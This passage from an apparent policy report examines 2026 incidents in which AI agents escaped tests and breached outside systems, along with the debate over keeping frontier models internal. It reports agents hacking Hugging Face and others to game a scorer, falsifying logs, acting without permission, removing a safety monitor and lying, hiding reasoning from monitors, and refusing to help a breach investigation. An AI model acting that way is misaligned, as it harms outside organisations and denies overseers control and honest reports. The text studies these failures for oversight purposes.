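Excluding Chinese companies also affects people who use their products outside China. Gorsky cites an estimate that Huawei built 70% of Africa's 4G networks. African states chose Chinese suppliers for their competitive equipment, quick construction and financing, years before anyone could know that a supplier's nationality would determine its access to the best tool for finding flaws. Huawei published about 19 flaws a month before the launch and 12 a month from June to September, while Microsoft's monthly figure rose from about 100 to 592. Huawei's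 decline could have causes other than its exclusion, and the company may have repaired flaws without publishing them.

African organisations that use Windows or Firefox still get some of the benefit, because they can install the same updates as everyone else. For the rest of the benefit, Gorsky recommends sharing information about threats with international organisations, adopting European safety rules and negotiating with the companies that own the models. Much of this depends on whether outsiders are willing to share.

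Hugging Face had a different problem. Commercial models refused to help it investigate the July break-in, so its staff turned to GLM-5.2. The models' safeguards caused those refusals, which are a drawback of restricting what users can do, regardless of who belongs to Project Glasswing. Mosk notes that Anthropic, like OpenAI, offers less restricted models to vetted security professionals. This helps only organisations that apply in time, because a company under attack can't wait long for approval. Commey recommends measuring separately how much misuse the safeguards prevent and how much legitimate work they obstruct.

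### Whether wider access would have protected more people

The usual reply to these complaints is that wider access would also have helped attackers. In the game Landolt and colleagues designed, defenders gain an advantage only if they get the model first.

This is a good argument against general release, but many critics want something more limited. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) says that greater openness need not mean making such models widely available. It asks for independent audits, published performance figures and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. Anthropic also thinks access will have to grow, and wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. But each new member adds to the risk of misuse or unauthorised access.

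The shortage of people to repair flaws is another reason to limit access at first. Maintainers were already asking Anthropic to slow down, so giving the model to thousands more researchers would mostly have added to the backlog of unrepaired flaws. Companies that can repair their own software are better candidates for early access. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic did not say how serious these flaws were, but it attributed the speed largely to the companies fixing their own code.

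By that reasoning, Huawei would have been a useful member, since it can fix equipment that much of Africa depends on. But Chinese law would have required it to tell the government within two days about any flaw the model found in its products, probably long before African operators could install a fix.

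## Withheld models that acted outside their tests

Anthropic could decide which organisations used Claude Mythos Preview, but it also had to control its models on its own computers and in its tests. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into other organisations' systems. These cases are the most direct evidence on whether developers control the models they keep.

### The attack on Hugging Face

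In July, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models with ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 real flaws. It ran tens of thousands of copies as agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its system, and obtained some private data and credentials for its messaging platform.

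The known damage was limited. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, all apparently connected with hacking benchmarks. But some agents copied private test data into a public dataset, and Hugging Face had to respond to a serious intrusion without knowing who was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement when OpenAI came forward.

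Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI chose the period studied and could remove confidential details, though the researchers reported no important cuts beyond those marked in the text.

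The agents were not trying to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI concluded that the agents were mainly looking for answers to their test, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the attack served to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents had tasks that may have no solution. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The attack didn't raise their scores, because most agents already had an answer that the scorer would have accepted. The agents' motive is somewhat reassuring, but an ordinary test still led to an attack on another company that nobody had asked for.

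The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, also took part. OpenAI ran the test without the protections it gives customers, and later found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also had monitors that read an agent's chain of thought, but they were not running on this test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Testers have a good reason to remove refusals, because they need to know everything a model can do, but that doesn't explain why the monitors were off.

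OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 5 July the security team responded to an outage that agents had caused, but the leaders in charge did not know about the message board, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings. The alert that led to the discovery of the breach came on 19 July, eight days after the agents had first entered Hugging Face's systems.

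By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An agent that gets out of its test can therefore weaken the developer's other protections, including those against theft. It can also make the evidence less reliable. In about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified part of the account of their actions, though only on a small scale.

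### Cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had got into the systems of three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the cases dated back to April and arose in misconfigured tests. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

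Meta disclosed its own case in August, which KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes in general terms as an AI system that hacked into somewhere it should not have been. Google's Gemini reached three companies in May, and this was confirmed in September. These two cases show that the problem extended beyond OpenAI and Anthropic, but there is too little detail to judge how serious it was elsewhere.

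Government testers had similar trouble. In early August, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported that agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during security evaluations. Cross's *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (2026) says AISI saw agents take such actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. The article appeared on a little-known site, so the figure needs some caution. If it is right, the rate in these runs was about 8%, and given the sample size, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 4% to 14%.

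### OpenAI's later disclosures

On 18 June, OpenAI agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that California later accused the company of unauthorised access to foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. The accusation probably refers to this case. Access to a database does not by itself mean that an agent copied anyone's records.

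The Medicare case was one of several that became public in late September. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, lists attempts to hack US government sites and the leak of 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. The leak was small, but it harmed customers directly, whereas OpenAI had said in August that the Hugging Face attack did not affect its customers' data.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run for another internal research model escaped and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI contained the incident, and no account describes damage to anyone else. The case is still important because it happened 25 days after the company published its report on Hugging Face and described its stronger controls.

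### Who knew, and when

A dash in the table means that the accounts cited above do not give the date.

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Affected party knew | Public knew, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 19 to 20 July | By 16 July, from its own investigation | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | – | – | 30 July, from Anthropic |
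| Meta | – | – | – | August, from Meta |
| Google and three companies | May | – | – | Confirmed in September |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 18 June | August | 10 September, from OpenAI | By 24 September, from news reports |
| OpenAI's training run | 20 September | Within minutes | – | By 26 September, from OpenAI |

Hugging Face found the attack and told the public before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day, though it would have struggled to keep quiet for long because a criminal complaint was open and Hugging Face was still investigating.

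The Australian government had no such warning and depended on OpenAI to tell it. OpenAI notified it 84 days after the access, having known for between 10 and 40 of those days, depending on when in August it found out. OpenAI may have spent some of that time checking what had happened. But a health system needs to hear about a possible intrusion early, even if the details are uncertain, so that it can preserve its records and look for damage.

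OpenAI had no formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public at the time. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported on 9 September that the company was still working on one. OpenAI therefore decided case by case what to publish and when. Even its long technical report on the Hugging Face attack left some questions unanswered, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

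### Why the type of model matters

The clearest evidence against the assurance comes from two internal research models, one behind most of the Hugging Face attack and the other behind the September escape. Customers had no access to either model, but the first still caused harm outside the company.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7 were commercial models, so their cases reveal little about withholding but more about safeguards. OpenAI had reduced the protections on the copies of Sol in its test, which made them more dangerous than the ones customers used. Anyone who judges a model's risk by the behavior of its public version could therefore badly underestimate its risk in a laboratory.

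Other cases may have resulted from a contractor's mistake. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reports that incidents at the three companies involved one outside contractor. If a contractor accidentally leaves a test connected to the internet, a model may attack a real company without defeating any barrier, and the contractor can correct the mistake. This is less alarming than an agent that finds its own way out, but the attacked organisation is no better off, and a developer that promises containment is also responsible for its contractors. A contractor's mistake can't explain the main attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI traced to its own research systems.

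### How many incidents there were

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack and related events. Bonta's office says that OpenAI told the public its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) notes that the state also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims, so a court may have to consider that assurance.

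The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By then it had publicly reported 27 such incidents. The incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks, since an agent can reach the internet without breaking into anything. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and said that it would keep working with Bonta's office.

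*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI had answered subpoenas with "just a smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A company facing a lawsuit has reasons to limit what it hands over, and the state may want to make that look sinister. But if the count of 80 is accurate, people who relied on OpenAI's public statements knew about only a minority of the incidents.

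Mills had already reported a much larger number in September. Her sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Most had caused no known real-world harm. The total included failed attempts, as well as tests in which the companies had deliberately provoked bad behaviour.

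Such a total is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests the companies ran. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of one test, in which the task could not be solved any other way. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 attempts. Ordinary tasks should produce far fewer attempts, so the percentage can't be applied to everything a developer does. Mills's sources said that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, which makes a total in the tens of thousands plausible even if misbehaviour is rare.

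The number of organisations affected is a better guide to the risk for outsiders. By 23 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One incident can affect several organisations, and some of the activity may have been trivial. Still, many of those organisations presumably didn't know an OpenAI agent had been on their systems until OpenAI told them.

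### The pauses in training

OpenAI slowed its work twice after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its work on Astra, possibly the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability. Eight days later, the company announced a wider two-week pause in training for models intended for release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources to safety.

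OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to both the attack and early evidence that Astra might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen the security of its research systems, and it also locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible for the attack. It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, two days after publishing its report on the attack.

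The escape of 20 September came 23 days after that restart and led to a second, broader pause, which covered both training and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models. The company promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and it resumed on 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. The public learned of the restart more than three weeks later, on 23 October.

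During those 11 days, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, and the company repaired these before it resumed. According to The Tribune, OpenAI concluded that its agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. This conclusion does not rule out routes that are difficult to use or that the monitors would notice. METR and Redwood Research, which had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, said that they had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

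Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic, by contrast, saw no need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. But by the end of that month, Anthropic had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

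These pauses delayed the companies in a close race, which is evidence that they took the incidents seriously. But each company decided for itself when it was safe to continue, and the September escape shows that OpenAI's first judgement was at least partly wrong.

### Whether control is improving

People who think internal models endanger the public can cite all of this as evidence. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their tests. California called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested, without proper oversight, models it knew to be dangerous. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports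 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. The July agents were far from able to do this. They got in one another's way and spent days on an attack that could not improve their scores.

On a more favourable reading, developers found most of these incidents themselves, disclosed many of them and fixed what had gone wrong. Some people at OpenAI told Mills they regarded the Hugging Face incident as a one-off, caused by an unusual test of an unreleased model. OpenAI's experiments support part of this, since ordinary safeguards greatly reduced the dangerous behaviour.

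Detection has also become faster. In July, OpenAI took eight days to notice that agents had broken into another company. In September, by California's account, it noticed the escape within minutes. But nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours before people intervened, long enough for agents to do a lot of damage. In August, OpenAI had said that staff who received the most severe kind of alert should pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Either the company did not class the September alert as severe or its staff missed the deadline by a wide margin.

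The favourable reading also has to allow for undiscovered incidents. OpenAI discovered the Medicare access about two months late, while reviewing old activity for other reasons. Better monitors should find more such cases, so a rising count in the coming months would not prove that control is getting worse.

Later reports, up to December, mostly raised suspicions rather than confirming damage. In October, Cohere, an AI company that competes with Alibaba, claimed that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. Nobody appears to have verified the claim. In November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin repeated an unnamed contact's theory that superintelligence might have caused outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration. Investigators traced the outages to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and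 a router installation.

Some businesses have stopped relying on the developers' assurances. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) describes banks that now limit how long their own agents can work, deny them access to passwords and plan how to operate if they have to shut an agent down. No bank had suffered an incident of this kind. The precautions are sensible whether or not OpenAI's next model stays inside its tests, but they protect a bank mainly from its own agents and much less from other people's.

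The incidents also show that a model can attack an outsider during the developer's own tests, a risk that analyses of withholding tend to leave out. Commey's list of sudden losses under controlled access includes a compromised provider, for example, but not an attack of this kind. Publishing the model would not remove the risk, because a developer has to test a model before deciding whether to release it.

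## The dispute over keeping the strongest models inside companies

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a release because of its own tests of a new model. People had argued mainly about when to release GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview, since OpenAI soon published all of GPT-2 and Anthropic never presented its restriction on Mythos Preview as permanent. By November, people inside both companies were arguing about whether to release their strongest models at all, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

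### Two models that stayed inside

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools or services when that could be unsafe.

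Despite these faults, GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", stopping before a task is complete. The persistence that helps a model work around a broken program is dangerous when the model lacks permission to proceed. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the right balance was hard to find. OpenAI kept the underlying model and planned to look for the cause of the problem and continue refining the model.

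The next day, the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that collects scientists' comments for journalists, published *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. In it, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a fault appeared may leave the cause in place. A good score on OpenAI's tests would therefore not show whether the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had lost the fault or had only learned to pass the tests.

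Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He accepted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. His comparison fits the risk to customers better than the risk to bystanders, because a car with bad brakes endangers few people while it stays in the factory, whereas OpenAI's internal agents had already broken into another company. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was less impressed, and complained that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". He wanted governments to set enforceable limits.

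Companies also withhold models for reasons largely unrelated to danger. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes Model 2, which Anthropic mentioned in a risk report in August. Anthropic said Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains without intending to release them. Its staff used Model 2 and Claude Mythos 5 "heavily" for programming, agent work and producing data. Model 2 was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than that from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The number of unreleased models is therefore a poor guide to how many a company considers too dangerous to sell.

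### The report of 24 November

Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far stronger than anything they sold, and that many employees doubted the companies could release them safely. Her more than two dozen sources said that in internal tests these models had become very hard, and at times impossible, to contain or control.

They blamed this partly on reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries many approaches and earns rewards for success. More capable models are better at earning rewards by cheating, which can include getting around a safety barrier. Monitoring was also becoming less reliable. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) repeats the sources' claim that the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning entirely or written a "cover story" for the people checking it. One researcher told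 Mills that if developers keep making models smarter until the models surpass humans, they "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

Some of Mills's sources believed that researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. A separate argument was about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A person could favour internal-only use and still want to train stronger models, or could consider even internal use too risky.

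OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. It had published some of these requirements six days earlier. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), OpenAI now requires frontier training to be isolated from the internet and assesses risks at several stages of development. Inc. Russia describes a system called Control Room, which lets staff follow the computing jobs that models run inside the company and stop them quickly.

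Asked about internal-only use, Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that Anthropic was responsible for monitoring training and internal use. Business Today reports that the company had already delayed pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, for a recent model to strengthen security. Neither company announced a decision to stop releasing or training frontier models.

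### What unnamed sources can establish

Two dozen people describing the same argument is good evidence that the argument is taking place. A reporter can compare their accounts, and neither company's published reply denied that the debate existed. But the number of sources is weak evidence of how common the worry is. Suppose, hypothetically, that the two companies employ 10,000 people and 1% are badly worried. That would be 100 people, about four times as many as Mills needed, even though the other 99% felt differently.

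The sources may also have been less independent than readers might assume from their number, because colleagues discuss the same test results. They included people both inside and outside Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Інше ТВ's *Біда. Розробники ШІ вже не знають, як його контролювати* (2026), a Ukrainian version of the article. Without access to the models, readers can't check whether "impossible to control" means that a model defeated every barrier or that it ignored instructions in a test designed to provoke it.

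Named researchers had already made some of the same claims in public. In a September post quoted by Axios, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he believed that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. In Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations* (2026), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said that alignment auditing (checking whether a model has the goals its developer intended) was "starting to get really hard".

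Some public evidence also supports the claim about hidden reasoning. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but said this was unintentional and denied that the reasoning had moved into a hidden layer. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, called the loss of insight "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face". In October, OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). If a model on public sale did that, it is believable that stronger ones wrote cover stories, though how often they did so is unknown.

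### What internal-only use would prevent

The best argument for internal-only use seems to be that far fewer people can misuse a model if only employees have access to it, and criminals outside the company cannot jailbreak it. This holds provided that nobody steals the model and that rivals don't soon release a similar one. The argument is weaker if the company removes the safeguards from its internal copies, because a single careless or malicious employee can then use capabilities that would be blocked for any customer.

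The company can also monitor its own staff and machines more closely than it can monitor millions of customers. Control Room is an example. But monitoring helps only if people can interpret what they see, and both companies report that this is getting harder. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability. OpenAI's September escape also continued for two hours after the company noticed it.

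A third advantage is that a company can switch off an internal model without breaking a promise to any customer. OpenAI did something close to this when it halted internal use of its frontier models for 11 days in September. But switching a model off becomes disruptive once the company's own work depends on it. If Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 and Model 2, its programmers would lose tools they use heavily. Switching a model off also can't undo an attack it has already carried out.

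Anthropic's spokesperson was right that internal use isn't safe, but that isn't a reason to release a model. A company that releases a model keeps using it internally, so release adds the risks from customers to the risks of internal use.

### What internal-only use would hide

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* suggested that companies might start routinely keeping their best models for internal use. Fewer outsiders would then test them. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI raised this problem in July in a comment on an open letter, whose signatures and comments are copied in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). He feared that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced abilities into private systems "beyond independent scrutiny", which might slow access without slowing the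 frontier. A company can let selected outsiders test an unreleased model, as Anthropic did with AISI, so internal-only use does not have to mean secrecy. But when a product is widely used, thousands of people the company did not choose also test it.

The public would also know less about what AI can do. Jason Wolfe, another OpenAI employee, wrote in the same collection that democratic decisions are impossible if people lack the necessary information, and asked for more openness about internal deployment. Companies can publish information about a model without releasing it. Outsiders learned something from Anthropic's description of Model 2 and from the mathematical proofs that both companies produced with unreleased models. However, the companies chose what to describe, and a proof shows what a model can do at its best but not how it behaves when something goes wrong.

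Critics also object that internal-only use gives a few companies sole control of a very powerful tool. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, an AI company, warned that many proposals for a pause would concentrate power in a few hands. Hosted access doesn't fully solve this, because the provider still decides who may use the model and for what. Releasing the weights would spread the power more widely, but it couldn't be undone. Competition offers some protection, since an open model reached roughly the level of Mythos Preview within six months. That protection would fail if the leading company used its private model to widen its lead.

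This possibility is why people worry that AI research could speed up out of public view. A company could use its best model to design a better one, then use that one to design the next. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) considers the risks when AI agents do or greatly accelerate much of the work of AI development. Two of its four recommendations are that developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even when this work is automated, and should have robust tools for detecting agents that seriously misuse the company's computing power. According to the paper, nobody has clear criteria for when human approval of such work is meaningful.

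There are signs that the process has begun. Anthropic reported in August that its models' ability to carry out AI research was improving faster. An analyst known as ChrisGPT told Axios that Anthropic would probably reach artificial general intelligence first if other companies slowed down and it did not pause internally. But releasing the model would not stop its developer from using it for research, and would give competitors the same help. The danger is a reason for rules on internal use, whether or not the company also sells the model.

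Internal-only use may also be hard to sustain. Training frontier models is expensive, and Inc. Russia points out that a company that delays a release can lose customers to competitors while investors expect steady improvement. A company might therefore sincerely plan to keep a model private, then abandon that plan when a rival releases something similar.

### Limited access for science and business

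Mills's report mentions a compromise in which companies would sell their strongest models only through restricted products for companies, scientists and mathematicians. NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'* describes a similar idea of giving access to a limited group of business and research users.

This works best where people can check a result without having the model. Mathematicians can examine a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without access to the version of Claude that helped produce it, and they can't use the proof to hack anything. It works less well where the useful result is itself dangerous, such as a working exploit. Limited access could bring in revenue and share some benefits, but the company would still run the full model on its own machines to produce those results, so the people in Mills's report who feared the models themselves would have no less reason to worry.

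### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki made a more ambitious proposal on 22 November, two days before Mills's report. In a post titled "Perplexity and Intelligence", he asked developers to agree on limits on training that they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. These limits would therefore apply even to a model that its developer never meant to release.

Researchers used the proposed measure to compare GPT-2 with its predecessors. A model reads a text and assigns a probability, *p*, to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* for the tokens that came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. If a model always gave the right token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity would be 0.69 and its perplexity would be 2.

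Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the levels at which OpenAI says new abilities appeared. The middle columns of the table convert these levels into perplexities and the typical (geometric average) probability of the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities at that level, according to OpenAI |
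|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | More new abilities expected, nature unknown |

The differences look tiny, but OpenAI links each one to a large change in what models can do. Pachocki said that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level, and that OpenAI might not be testing for the next ones. He expected current alignment auditing methods to get worse, and thought that AI could help bring many rapid advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027". He therefore wanted a limit based on a general measure instead of a test for each danger. He gave a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring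 as an example of what developers should achieve before crossing that limit.

Pachocki listed several weaknesses himself, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Developers test on different texts, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which rivals presumably can't use. Microsoft's AI chief made the same objection about comparing companies, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Ten months before the proposal, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical proof in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* to argue that perplexity can be a poor basis for choosing between models. This matters less for following a broad trend, as Pachocki wants to do, than for picking the more accurate of two models.

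A more serious weakness is that perplexity measures pretraining, while Mills's sources blamed reinforcement learning, which comes later. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still train a more dangerous model. Pachocki proposed combining perplexity with "other measurements", but the limit would then depend heavily on those.

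Sam Altman called Pachocki's post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as noting that Pachocki did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. He also set no first limit or date, and reports of the post mention no other developer that agreed to the proposal. Until others do, it binds no company, including OpenAI, though the post does provide useful data about OpenAI's own progress.

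### The employees' letter

Houghton's and Wolfe's comments appear in the collection belonging to "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that AI company employees published in late July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The blogger thezvi endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and stressed that it was about preparing to coordinate later and did not demand a change of speed now. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague.

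The signatories' main argument is that no company or country can safely slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each get 3 points if both slow down and 2 if both race, while a company that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both slow down than if they both race. The comparison is slightly too simple, because OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra within two weeks of the letter without waiting for anyone else. Still, a company may be able to pause alone only for a short time.

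On 28 July there were 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, and the total soon passed 1,200. Dario Amodei and Pachocki both signed, so this was not a staff protest against management. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to an improvised one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

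Of the 1,134 people who signed the letter, 267, nearly a quarter, did not give their names, even though the letter was mild and their own bosses signed it too. It is therefore not suspicious that Mills's sources also stayed anonymous.

### What the alarm does to the companies' credibility

Employees' alarm makes the companies' assurances much less believable and their warnings only slightly more so, because Pachocki, Amodei and others had already said publicly that progress was too fast for safety work. IBTimes UK notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their flotation price for the first time in premarket trading on the day of Mills's report. The report may not have caused the fall, but the fall doesn't support the suspicion that such warnings are advertising, since it gives no sign that the alarm was good for business.

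The assurances lose more credibility because outsiders have to rely largely on the people who operate the controls to learn whether they work, and some of those people now say the controls are failing. The companies also have reasons to sound calm. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described in September how both companies had to persuade investors that they were growing quickly and governments that their models were not an unacceptable risk.

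The conflict between the employees' statements and the company's may be smaller than it looks. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". A model can be hard to control in tests and still be unlikely to cause a catastrophe, if it lacks the ability or any lasting aim to cause one. Both the employees' and the company's statements could also have been true at the time, because the models improved between August and November. Alarm among employees does not necessarily mean that a company is badly managed, since one whose employees never worried about such models would deserve less trust. It is more troubling that some of them took their fears to a journalist, which suggests that they did not expect their executives to act on them.

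## What outsiders can check, and whether developers keep their commitments

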